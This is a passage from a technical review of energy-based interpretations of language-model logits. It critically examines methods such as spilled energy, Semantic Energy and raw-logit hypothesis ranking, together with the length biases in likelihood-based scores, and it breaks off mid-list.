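| Sum of log-sum-exps | 3.63 | 7.63 |
| NLL | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| Probability | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Sum of raw logits after the shift | 3 | 2 |

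"Very good" is 2.7 times as probable, but "quite good" has the higher sum of raw logits. Subtracting 4 from both logits that follow "quite", as in the last row, reverses the order of the raw sums but leaves every probability the same.

A shift at the first step would not affect the comparison here, because both texts share that context, but shifts after the texts diverge can. Adding 4 to every logit at every step also favours longer answers, because it raises a text's raw score by 4 per token.

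A language model already has an energy that avoids these problems. Dai and Du point out that the negative logs of its conditional probabilities sum to an energy, the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) adds that normalising each step normalises the whole distribution, so the partition function is 1.

Exponentiating each text's raw sum and dividing by the total of these exponentials also gives a distribution over texts. The four possible texts in the example have raw sums of 3, 2, 6 and 5, whose exponentials total 579. "Quite good" gets a probability of 403/579, or 0.70, compared with 0.20 under the language model. This distribution is a valid energy-based model, but it has not been trained.

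### From a sequence energy to next-token logits

Blondel and colleagues worked out which next-token logits would reproduce a given energy for whole texts. They first split the negative energy into one contribution per token:

-E(q,x) = Σ_t r(s_t, x_t)

Any energy allows such a split, because the last token can carry the whole amount. The required logits are

f(s, v) = r(s, v) + L(s+v)

where s+v is the context after adding token v. If v ends the text, the second term drops out.

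This is a form of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The soft version replaces that best value with a log-sum-exp over the values of all possible next actions. A token's logit therefore has to include the value of everything that could follow it.

The 0.70 in the example shows why. If the raw logits are used as the contributions r, the first-step logits must be 2 + 1.31 = 3.31 for "very" and 1 + 5.31 = 6.31 for "quite". The softmax then gives "quite" a probability of 0.95, and multiplying by the 0.73 for "good" gives the expected 0.70. The log-sum-exp of the two new logits is 6.36, which is the logarithm of the partition function, 579.

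Finding these logits from an energy means working backwards from the ends of all possible texts, so the cost grows exponentially with length. The reverse direction is cheap:

r(s, v) = f(s, v) - L(s+v)

For the original language model, this gives 0.69 for "very" and -4.31 for "quite". Adding the final logits, 1 and 5, gives totals of 1.69 for "very good" and 0.69 for "quite good". The totals differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. In general, the total equals log p(x|q) + L(q), and L(q) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so a sequence energy computed this way from a language model's logits ranks answers exactly as their NLL does.

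Blondel and colleagues also prove that next-token models and sequence energy models can reach the same minimum loss when trained on examples of prompts and answers. They tested this on synthetic data with a small vocabulary and short texts, so that they could compute the partition function exactly. A left-to-right transformer trained to predict next tokens and a bidirectional one trained to assign an energy to the whole sequence converged to the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training.

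### What the mapping leaves open

The exact results hold when texts have a maximum length and the logits can be any function of the context, as if a table stored a separate number for every context and token. A real network has limited capacity, and training may not reach the minimum. Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit differs from its ideal value by more than ε, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens. At 500 tokens, even an error of 0.01 per logit allows a divergence of up to 10.

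Blondel and colleagues also acknowledge that the left-to-right network's task is harder. A sequence energy scores a finished text, while next-token logits must estimate the value of all possible continuations from only the text so far. Whether a trained model does this well is an empirical question. They suggest that known planning failures of next-token models come from the difficulty of minimizing the training objective, not from the objective itself, but their models are tiny and don't test whether this holds for large ones.

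The reverse mapping works for any logits, including those of an untrained network, so the fact that a language model is "secretly" energy-based is not evidence that it has learned to plan.

L(s) in a trained model also does not measure how promising the text so far is. Subtracting 4 from every logit after "quite" lowers L there from 5.31 to 1.31. Under the mapping, the contribution of "quite" then rises by 4 and that of the next word falls by 4, so the total is the same. L has a definite meaning as a future value only if someone has fixed the contributions r in advance.

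Fine-tuning with a reward fixes an energy for whole answers in advance, and Blondel and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as distilling that energy into a language model. But the fine-tuning objective depends only on the token probabilities, so even reaching its optimum determines the logits only up to a constant at each step.

A training objective can include a term that uses this freedom, though the objectives of ordinary language models do not. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses the softmax's extra degree of freedom to define an energy inside an ordinary next-token network and trains the network as an energy-based model. The paper reports less incoherence on two language tasks and one vision task. It also reports less exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on real text but continues its own text when generating.

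### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, propose detecting a language model's errors from energies at consecutive steps. Their argument starts from the chain rule, which writes each token's probability as a ratio:

p(x_t|s_t) = p(x_1, ..., x_t) / p(x_1, ..., x_{t-1})

They read the numerator as the exponential of the chosen token's logit and the denominator as the sum of exponentials in the softmax. The probability of the first t tokens then appears twice, as the numerator at step t and as the denominator at step t+1. The two readings should agree, and any mismatch is the spilled energy:

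spill(x_t) = L(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t, x_t)

(The paper's definition changes sign between its first form, used here, and its expansion. The text says that wrong answers get higher values.)

The argument has a gap because the softmax fixes only the ratio. Multiplying the numerator and denominator at one step by the same number changes no probability. That number can differ between contexts, and nothing ties its value at one step to its value at the next. A model can therefore predict every token perfectly with any amount of spill, so the language modelling objective doesn't imply that the two values are equal. Minut and colleagues maintain that it does, though they concede that neither the network's design nor its training loss makes them equal.

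Zero spill would in fact be a strange property. It would require

L(s_{t+1}) = L(s_t) - NLL(x_t)

so the level of the logits would have to fall at every step by the NLL of the token just written. Over 500 tokens with an average NLL of 2, it would fall by 1,000. Models such as Llama and Mistral rescale the final hidden state before computing the logits, which keeps the logits within a limited range. They could not satisfy this condition on long texts even if training asked for it.

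Blondel and colleagues' mapping gives the spill a more natural interpretation as -r(s_t, x_t), the energy that the token contributes to the whole text. There is no reason for this energy to be zero. If the final token contributes only its negated logit, the spills over a text sum to NLL(x) - L(q). L(q) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ranking whole answers by total spill would give the same order as ranking them by NLL.

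For a single token, the spill also splits into two parts:

spill(x_t) = NLL(x_t) + L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)

The first part is the NLL, the usual measure of how unexpected the token was, and the rest is the change in level. In the example, "very" has a spill of -0.69 and "quite" has a spill of 4.31. The shift that changes no probability lowers the spill of "quite" to 0.31. A correlation between spill and error could come from either part, so it is useful to compare spill with the NLL alone.

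### How well spilled energy detects errors

Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on sums of 13-digit numbers with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. They made each wrong answer by adding a random offset to the right one. In the hardest version, the offset was only 1 to 10. Spilled energy separated right from wrong answers well in every version, and better than the raw logit. But the models did not produce these errors themselves. A model that can add will assign a low probability to an altered digit, so the NLL might have worked just as well.

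They then used nine benchmarks, covering trivia, mathematics, film reviews, pronoun resolution and other tasks, in which the models made the errors themselves. For open-ended answers, a second language model located the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital. When an answer had several tokens, they took the minimum or maximum of the scores, which they call pooling. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where chance is 0.5.

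| Language model | Raw logit, max | Marginal energy, min | Marginal energy, max | Spilled energy, min | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4B, instruct | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | not given |
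| Gemma 1B, instruct | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.69 | not given |

The probes are classifiers trained on the language model's internal activations. Their scores are averages over probes trained on each of the nine benchmarks. Probes work well on the benchmark they were trained on but transfer poorly to others. Spilled energy needs no training, and its average was higher than the probes' on all four models with a probe result. This comparison is the strongest evidence for spilled energy, though its performance varied widely. With the instruct version of Mistral, its AUROC was 0.97 on one set of trivia questions but about 0.5 on both pronoun tests.

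The comparison with the raw logit is less secure. For the base version of Llama 3, the main table reports only maximum pooling for the logit. In a fuller table in the appendix, the raw logit reached 0.73 with minimum pooling, higher than spilled energy's 0.69. None of the tables includes the NLL of the answer tokens, so they don't show whether the change in level adds anything to the NLL.

The choice of pooling seems to affect whether high or low energy counts as a sign of error, as well as which token is used. On the film reviews, the AUROCs of marginal energy under minimum and maximum pooling add up to exactly 1 for all six models, as they would if changing the pooling reversed the sign of a single score. The right choice varies between models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, marginal energy with maximum pooling scored 0.96 for the base version of Mistral and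 0.18 for its instruct version. A score of 0.18 means that the energy was informative but ranked correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. Marginal energy could easily behave like this because training doesn't fix its level. Spilled energy, which includes the NLL, scored at least 0.74 on MNLI for every model with the same pooling.

The method also depends on finding the answer tokens. Minut and colleagues report that finding them improved spilled energy's average by about 24%, compared with 9% for the raw logit. Elsewhere, spilled energy often gives false alarms, especially on punctuation and on words that begin a sentence, which the paper attributes to the many plausible tokens that can come next. So the score is better for checking a short answer within a text than for judging a long explanation.

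### Token energies in reinforcement learning

The marginal energy of a single step has also found a use in training agents, which are language models that act in an environment over several turns. At each turn the agent writes some reasoning and then a short action, such as a move in a puzzle. Standard reinforcement learning gives every token the same weight, although only the action affects the environment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, looked for the tokens that matter most. (They are not the He and colleagues who trained text classifiers with noise-contrastive estimation.)

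He and colleagues use -L(s_t) as the token energy and compute it with a frozen copy of the language model so that it doesn't drift during training. It depends on the context before a token and not on the token chosen. They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where actions made up only about 4% of the tokens. They had the agent attempt each puzzle several times and measured the variance of its rewards. High variance means that the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it has something to learn from the puzzle.

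The average energy of the action tokens had a rank correlation of 0.54 with this variance. The correlation was close to zero for reasoning tokens and for all tokens together. Averaging energy over a long response can therefore hide information found in only a few tokens.

The ActFocus method gives each reasoning token a weight of 0.1 and each action token a weight between 1 and 1.5, depending on how its energy compares with that of the other action tokens in the batch. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised final success rates in all eight combinations of task and model size. The largest gain was on small Sudoku grids, from 16.2% to 81.4%. Results with GRPO, another common algorithm, were mixed. Success on Sokoban rose from 0% to 23.2%, but on FrozenLake, a navigation puzzle with slippery ground, it fell from 12.5% to 6.8%.

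Most of the reweighting comes from giving the reasoning tokens less weight, which has nothing to do with energy. An experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, separates the two effects. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent bought an item that matched the request.

| Token weights | Success |
|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 22.7% |
| Reasoning played down, all actions equal | 29.7% |
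| Also weighted by policy NLL | 26.2% |
| Also weighted by entropy | 30.9% |
| Also weighted by energy | 36.7% |

Here entropy measures how widely the frozen model spreads its probability over the next token, and policy NLL is the NLL of the chosen token under the model in training. He and colleagues think energy did better than entropy because it keeps the absolute scale of the logits, which the softmax discards. That scale is the free level, so the result would suggest that the level carries useful information in practice. But the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from only 256 test episodes, which alone gives a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap between energy and entropy is under 6 points. Doubling the strength of the energy weighting from its best setting also cut success from 39.8% to 25.4%, below the result with no energy weighting.

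He et al. interpret high energy as uncertainty about the next token, but, as with image classifiers, several large logits can produce both low energy and low confidence. The correlation on Sokoban concerns how much a puzzle's outcomes vary, so it helps decide where to concentrate training but doesn't show that an agent's lower-energy attempts are better.

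## Scoring answers and hypotheses by raw logits

The negated raw logit of a token equals its NLL minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits at that step, and ordinary training does not constrain the log-sum-exp. A score that averages raw logits over a text therefore improves on NLL only if the log-sum-exp happens to carry useful information. Two groups have tried such scores on whole texts without further training. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect wrong answers to factual questions. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) uses them to pick a research paper's true hypothesis from a list of sixteen.

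### When every sample agrees

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. One way to catch them, called semantic entropy, has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Rescale the answers' probabilities so that they total one, and add them up within each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group totals. High entropy means that the model's answers disagree.

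Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital five times, and the five answers have equal probability. If three are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", the group totals are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. If all five are the same, whether "Canberra" or "Sydney", there is one group with a total of 1 and the entropy is zero.

Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy for this case, which is common. When all of Qwen3-8B's samples agreed on a question from a Chinese trivia set, 44% of the answers were wrong. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a Baidu model, 14% of such answers were wrong on the English set TriviaQA.

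Their method keeps the groups but drops the probabilities. The energy of an answer is the average of its tokens' negated logits. The energy of a group C is

E(C) = (1/n) Σ E(x), summed over the answers x in C

where n is the total number of samples, including those outside the group. Every answer receives the energy of its group, and low energy counts as a sign of reliability.

Semantic Energy sums over the group but divides by n, so a group's energy is the negative of its average logit multiplied by its share of the samples. Suppose four of five answers agree and have an average logit of 20, while the fifth has 22. The energies are -16 and -4.4, so the majority answer looks more reliable even though its average logit is lower. The score therefore depends partly on how many samples agree. When they all agree, the share is 1 and only the average logit matters.

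The vote depends on the level of the logits. Subtracting 25 from every logit wouldn't change the model's probabilities, but it would change the averages to -5 and -3 and the energies to 4 and 0.6. The lone answer would then look more reliable than the majority. The method needs logits that are mostly positive, which the training loss doesn't guarantee.

### Results on factual questions

Ma and colleagues used AUROC to compare how well the two methods tell right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns cover only questions on which all samples agreed. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

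| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Share of agreed answers that were right | Semantic Energy, agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese trivia | 0.716 | 0.761 | 55.8% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 75.1% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese trivia | 0.774 | 0.802 | 77.0% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 85.9% | 0.658 |

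Semantic Energy did better in all four cases, by 3 to 6 points overall and by 13 points on average when the samples agreed. It also did better when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering and only the final answer counted. Giving each answer its group's energy worked better than using the answer's own energy.

An AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is still a weak signal, and the comparison doesn't show that the signal comes from the raw logits. When all the sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is zero because it rescales their probabilities to total one. The average NLL of the tokens isn't rescaled this way, so it still varies between such questions. For example, it is 0.05 if the model gives each token of the agreed answer a probability of 0.95, and 0.69 if it gives each token 0.5. Average NLL might have detected the errors equally well, but Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their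 only baseline.

### The constant partition function

Ma and colleagues justify raw logits with an argument about missing options. The softmax divides by a sum over the model's vocabulary, whereas the space of possible next tokens in the real world is, they argue, infinite. They therefore multiply the softmax probability by the fraction of this larger space that the vocabulary covers. With L(s_t) for the log-sum-exp over the vocabulary and Z_t for the sum over the larger space, the corrected probability is

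exp(f(s_t, x_t) - L(s_t)) × exp(L(s_t)) / Z_t = exp(f(s_t, x_t)) / Z_t

The sum over the vocabulary cancels in the corrected probability, but Z_t remains. Because Z_t cannot be computed, the paper assumes "for simplicity" that it is the same at every step. Ranking by the corrected probability is then equivalent to ranking by the raw logit.

The supposed coverage of the vocabulary depends almost entirely on the assumption that Z_t is constant. Adding 5 to every logit in one context changes no prediction, but under this assumption it multiplies the coverage by about 148, and the coverage can exceed 100%. It is also unclear what the missing options would be, since modern tokenisers can spell out any text from smaller pieces.

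If we instead assume that the sum over the vocabulary is constant, L is the same at every step, and the average raw logit ranks texts exactly as the average NLL does. Strong z-loss training pushes a model towards a constant L.

Ma and colleagues concede that logits "are not strictly equivalent to energy". They attribute any resemblance to the network's initialisation and to regularisation during training, because, they write, the cross-entropy loss is invariant to the scale of the logits. (Strictly, it is invariant to an added constant, not to scale.)

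### Independent use of Semantic Energy

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, included semantic entropy and Semantic Energy among six uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, the two predicted errors about equally well, with neither consistently ahead. The study used other language models and passed each score through a small trained network before measuring its performance, so it isn't an exact replication. Still, its results don't support a general advantage for logits.

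Their results also bear on Ma and colleagues' explanation that entropy reflects only randomness in the answers, while energy also reflects the model's lack of knowledge. Some questions produce varied answers because they are ambiguous. For example, the answer to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could be an anagram or dyslexia. If energy isolated missing knowledge, it should respond less to ambiguity than entropy does. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, both scores were about equally weak at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions. On a set built around ambiguity, both had an AUROC of 0.54. On TriviaQA, entropy had 0.56 and energy 0.57.

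*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that Semantic Energy requires a model's logits, which developers of closed models often don't provide. The paper's own methods use the probabilities of the most likely tokens across several samples. It reports that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence remain hard to identify.

### Picking the true hypothesis out of sixteen

Rajwal and colleagues scored the same texts by average NLL and by average raw logit, a comparison missing from *Semantic Energy*. Their data came from *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of recent research papers in twelve disciplines. Each of the 1,323 papers comes with a summary of earlier work, a research question and sixteen candidate hypotheses, one of which is the paper's own.

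A language model reads the background, the question and one candidate. The score is an average over the candidate's tokens only, so that being short doesn't by itself raise or lower a candidate's rank. The model repeats this for each of the sixteen candidates, and the one with the lowest score ranks first. Random guessing would put the true hypothesis first for 6.25% of papers.

The raw score is the average NLL minus the average log-sum-exp, L, so it can reverse a ranking by NLL. Suppose candidate A has an average NLL of 2.0 and an average L of 20, while B has 2.5 and 21. Lower is better on both measures, so A ranks first by NLL, but B ranks first by raw score, -18.5 to -18, because its 5% higher L outweighs its 25% higher NLL.

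Rajwal and colleagues tested seven open models. The table gives the percentage of papers for which the true hypothesis ranked first and the percentage of one-to-one comparisons with other candidates that it won (chance is 50%).

| Language model | First, NLL | First, raw logit | Change | Comparisons won, NLL | Comparisons won, raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 53.1 | +20.9 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
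| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8 | 45.8 | +9.0 | 74.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 41.1 | +8.4 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8 | 24.9 | -2.9 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4 | 32.7 | 24.6 | -8.1 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6 | 26.3 | -8.3 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2 | 13.5 | -21.7 | 73.2 | 45.8 |
| Average | 33.1 | 32.8 | -0.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |

Averaged over the models, the two scores tie on first places. Raw logits helped three models and hurt four. GPT OSS did about equally well under both scores, but Phi-4 and Gemma 4 lost about as much with raw logits as Mistral gained, and for each of them the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap. The paper nevertheless describes the results for all three models as roughly comparable under the two scores.

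### The best of fourteen combinations

The paper's most striking figure is 53.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested. Rajwal and colleagues warn that they picked it after seeing the results, as the highest of fourteen combinations of model and score, so it should count as an upper bound.

Luck in the choice of papers can't explain the figure. The standard error of each percentage is about 1.4 points, so if all fourteen combinations were equally good, the best would typically exceed the average by only about 2.4 points, but it exceeded it by 20. On these papers and candidates, the level of Llama 3.2 1B's logits did help to identify the true hypothesis.

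Nobody knew beforehand which model this would work for. Ranking by NLL with one of the seven models, chosen at random, would have scored between 27.8% and 36.8%. Ranking by raw logits would have scored between 13.5% and 53.1%, and no higher on average. A small labelled set could identify a good combination, but the raw-logit method would then require labels.

Model size doesn't reliably predict which models gain either. The two Llama models gained the most, the smaller more than the larger, but Gemma 2 is also small and lost the most. The two Llama models may also differ in more than size, because the paper's references point to the instruction-tuned version of the 1B model and the base version of the 3B model.

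### Logit capping in Gemma

Rajwal and colleagues offer a conjecture about why Gemma 2 did so badly. Gemma 2 squeezes its final logits with the function

capped logit = 30 tanh(logit / 30)

which keeps them between -30 and 30. Small logits hardly change (10 becomes 9.6), but large ones shrink a lot: 30 becomes 22.8 and 60 becomes 28.9. The raw score depends on exactly the magnitudes that the cap compresses.

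Capping greatly shrinks the differences between large logits. Raising a logit from 42 to 43, for example, raises its capped value by only about 0.2. How much this affected the ranking depends on the size of Gemma 2's uncapped logits, which Rajwal and colleagues don't report.

Capping preserves the order of individual logits but can reverse the order of their averages. Suppose one text has two tokens with uncapped logits of 60 and 10, and another has two with logits of 30 and 30. The first text has the higher average before capping, 35 to 30, but the second has the higher average after capping, 22.8 to 19.3. NLL is safer because Gemma 2 was trained with the cap, so its probabilities already reflect it.

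As further support, Rajwal and colleagues note that Gemma 4 12B, which they describe as uncapped, reached 26.3% with raw logits. That description is doubtful. According to the documentation of Meta's fairseq2 library, all the Gemma 4 models it supports cap their final logits at 30. Its list includes the 31B model but not the 12B, though Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* says the two have the same decoder structure. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026) includes a capping option for the 12B model but doesn't show the released model's setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention capping in its account of the architecture.

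If Gemma 4 12B caps its logits, it can't serve as the uncapped comparison, and the cap alone can't explain why one Gemma model lost 22 points and the other 8. Phi-4 also lost 8 points, and the paper doesn't suggest that it has a cap. Undoing the tanh before averaging would test the conjecture on the same model and candidates.

Gemma 2's raw scores ranked the true hypothesis first twice as often as chance would, yet it won only 45.8% of its comparisons with other candidates. Rajwal and colleagues call that win rate indistinguishable from chance, but with 1,323 papers its standard error is at most 1.4 points. If both figures are right, the true hypothesis must often have ranked near the bottom as well as at the top. This suggests that true hypotheses differ from the other candidates in some way that affects Gemma 2's logits, though not consistently in one direction.

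### Agreement between models

All seven models ranked the true hypothesis first for 167 papers (12.6%) by NLL, but for only 3 papers (0.2%) by raw logits.

Some of this gap follows from Gemma 2's poor result, since all seven models can't be right on more papers than the weakest of them gets right. But that limit is about 179 papers for raw logits and 368 for NLL, and the models reached less than 2% of it by raw logits and 45% by NLL. If the seven had made their correct choices independently, the expected number of papers they all got right would be below one for either score.

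This is expected if the level of a model's logits reflects its own training history. NLL depends only on probabilities, which all the models fitted to large, overlapping collections of text, so they tend to assign high probability to the same hypotheses. Nothing similar aligns their logit levels. Agreement between models wouldn't prove a ranking correct, since they could all give better scores to the same writing style, but the lack of agreement on raw logits makes it unlikely that these measure a signal of truth shared by the models.

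The paper does not report a ranking of the candidates by average L alone, which would separate the two parts of the score. If L identified the true hypothesis for Llama 3.2 1B but not for Phi-4, the next step would be to find which features of the text L varies with.

### The comparison with GPT-5

The paper's title states that logit-based energy scoring outperforms a prompted judge. "Energy" here includes NLL, which the paper calls a softmax energy score, so the claim doesn't depend on raw logits. The judge, GPT-5, received all sixteen candidates in one prompt. It ranked the true hypothesis first for 16.6% of papers and in its top five for 41.7%. All the models did better than GPT-5 when scoring by NLL, and all except Gemma 2 did better than GPT-5 when scoring by raw logits.

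The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one closed model, GPT-5, with one prompt. In that prompt, they asked for a ranking of all sixteen candidates and then for only the top five. Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark's ranking task around comparing two hypotheses at a time, which they describe as more robust. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so its score is poor evidence of how well current models can judge.

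The answer format badly distorts one result. Rajwal and colleagues report that the true hypothesis won only 37.4% of its comparisons under GPT-5's ranking, which is worse than chance. But for the 58.3% of papers where GPT-5 left the true hypothesis out of its top five, Rajwal and colleagues placed it last, at sixteenth, even though GPT-5 did not rank the eleven candidates it left out. Placing the true hypothesis in the middle of those eleven instead gives 56.8%, which is above chance but still below every NLL result.

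GPT-5's results also vary widely between disciplines. In material science, its top five included the true hypothesis for 57.5% of papers, compared with 43.5% for NLL averaged over the open models. In earth science, the figure was 18.5%, well below the 31% that random choice would give. Ignorance of the subject would lead to results near chance. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the prompt asks for the most plausible and well-supported hypotheses, and a hypothesis published in a leading journal may look less plausible than a safer alternative.

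### What makes the true hypothesis stand out

Rajwal and colleagues consider whether the models had memorised the papers. The papers all appeared in 2024 or later, and the two Llama models, which had the best results, were trained on data ending in December 2023. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the highest scores, though preprints of some papers may have been online before the cutoff.

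Writing style is harder to rule out. Rajwal and colleagues warn that domain experts wrote the true hypotheses, which may therefore read more fluently than the alternatives. According to the benchmark's own description, however, Liu and colleagues had a language model extract each hypothesis from its paper, using repeated rounds of self-correction. Five doctoral students checked 62 papers and found major errors in the extracted material for 8% of them.

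This doesn't remove the problem. If the true hypotheses and the alternatives came from different procedures, they may differ in vocabulary, detail or phrasing, which affect both NLL and raw logits. A model could then identify the true hypothesis from these differences alone, regardless of its scientific merit. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite each true hypothesis and its alternatives in the same style before comparing them.

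Rajwal and colleagues plan to have experts independently rank unpublished hypotheses for open research questions. No model could have seen these hypotheses in training. They would judge a score by how closely its ranking matches the experts' ranking.

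## Why the lowest-energy text may not be the best one

The energies in the preceding sections measure different things, so a low energy doesn't always mean a text is good. The table shows what each energy would measure if its training fully succeeded.

| Energy | What it measures | What a low value favours |
|---|---|---|
| JEM, marginal energy | Density of the training data | Common texts |
| JEM, joint energy with "correct" | Probability that a text occurs and is correct | Common correct texts |
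| Residual energy | Ratio of machine to human density | Texts that people write more often than the generator does |
| EORM | Ratio of incorrect to correct density, for one question | Answers that are probably right |
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Probability of the text, token by token | Predictable texts |
| Negated raw logits | NLL minus a level that training leaves free | Varies between models |

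Only EORM's energy is meant to measure correctness alone, but EORM and the discriminators used in residual energies lose accuracy on text from language models they were not trained on. Rankings based on raw logits rarely agree between models. The problems below can affect an energy even when it measures roughly the right thing.

### Length

Suppose a 10-token answer has an NLL of 1.0 per token and a 40-token answer has 0.6. The totals are 10 and 24, so the short answer ranks first by total and the long one by average. The total is the true energy of the whole text, and it makes the short answer about 1.2 million times as probable as the long one. But long answers have low probabilities mainly because each additional token could have been something else, so a low probability is only weak evidence of low quality.

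The usual correction for length is to average over tokens. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) does this to compare preferred and rejected responses of different lengths. But the average favors longer texts, because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. In the texts that *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) examined, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. If a text starts at 1.0 nat per token (the unit of NLL with natural logarithms) and follows this trend, its average NLL falls to 0.92 after 40 tokens and 0.80 after 60.

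Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found both length biases in systems that recommend products by generating their titles. (They are not the Li and colleagues who criticised logit scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs.) Ranking by summed log-likelihood recommended too many products with short titles, and dividing by the number of tokens recommended too many with long ones. At each step, these systems allow only tokens that continue some title in the catalogue, so once the first few words of a long title have identified the product, the remaining tokens are almost certain. Those tokens add length but hardly any NLL, which lowers the title's NLL per token.

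For example, suppose title A has three tokens at 1.0 nat each, while title B has three tokens at 1.2 nats each and six more at zero because the catalogue forces them. A has the lower total (3.0 nats versus 3.6), but B has the lower average per token (0.4 nats versus 1.0).

LBR therefore weights each token's NLL by the logarithm of the number of tokens allowed at that step and divides by the sum of the weights. Forced tokens get a weight of zero. If every other step allowed the same number of tokens, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.2, so A ranks first again. On a dataset of toy purchases, this change raised NDCG@5 from 0.0130 to 0.0195. NDCG@5 measures how high the user's next choice ranks among the top five recommendations. But the method depends on a catalogue to limit the allowed tokens. In free text every token is allowed at every step, so all the weights are equal and the score is the ordinary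 average again.

The number of tokens also depends on how the tokeniser splits words. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares language models' scores for grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. Its tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexive pronouns whole, which distorts comparisons by summed log-probability. Averaging log-probability over tokens causes a different error. Words such as "ever" usually need a negative word earlier in the sentence, so the grammatical version is longer, and averaged scores made a control model appear to have learned this rule when it had not. *Under the Influence* concludes that averaging replaces the length bias with one that depends on tokenisation.

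Dividing by the number of characters avoids part of this problem. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that this method often ranked candidate answers better than dividing by the number of tokens on two common-sense benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, but not for every training method.

A more general remedy is to estimate the length effect from data. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that predicts a score from output length, then keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If 10-token answers typically score 1.1 and 40-token answers 0.7, both answers in the opening example are 0.1 better than expected, so they tie. The correction improved uncertainty scores for translation, summarisation and question answering, including scores already averaged over tokens. But it would also remove a real connection between length and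 quality, for instance if short answers tend to be incomplete.

Scores from a trained network can have a length bias too. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found one in models that predict the quality of a translation without a reference translation, and using larger models did not remove it. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying its prediction by the length, reduced the bias on longer texts.

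Length matters more for some scores and tasks than for others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested an uncertainty score with and without length normalisation on five sets of short-answer questions about images, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.01. That score uses more than token probabilities, and short answers leave less room for a length bias than long explanations do.

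### Energies from different prompts

EORM's energies have a free constant for each question, so a system can't safely compare them across questions.

One simple approach is to normalise the likelihoods over the candidates for each prompt. *JET* (2026) gives an example with two answers whose likelihoods are 0.06 and 0.02. Dividing by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25, and any constant shared by the two log-likelihoods cancels. But each answer's share depends on the other candidates, so adding a duplicate of the second answer lowers the first answer's share to 0.60. A high share also doesn't mean that an answer is good, because one bad answer can be much more likely than other bad answers.

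Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, built this kind of normalisation into training. Their model, JRC, predicts whether users will click on advertisements. It outputs two logits, one for "click" and one for "no click", and Sheng and colleagues interpret them as joint energies in the same way as JEM. The loss has two parts:

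1. Ordinary cross-entropy on the two logits of each advertisement.
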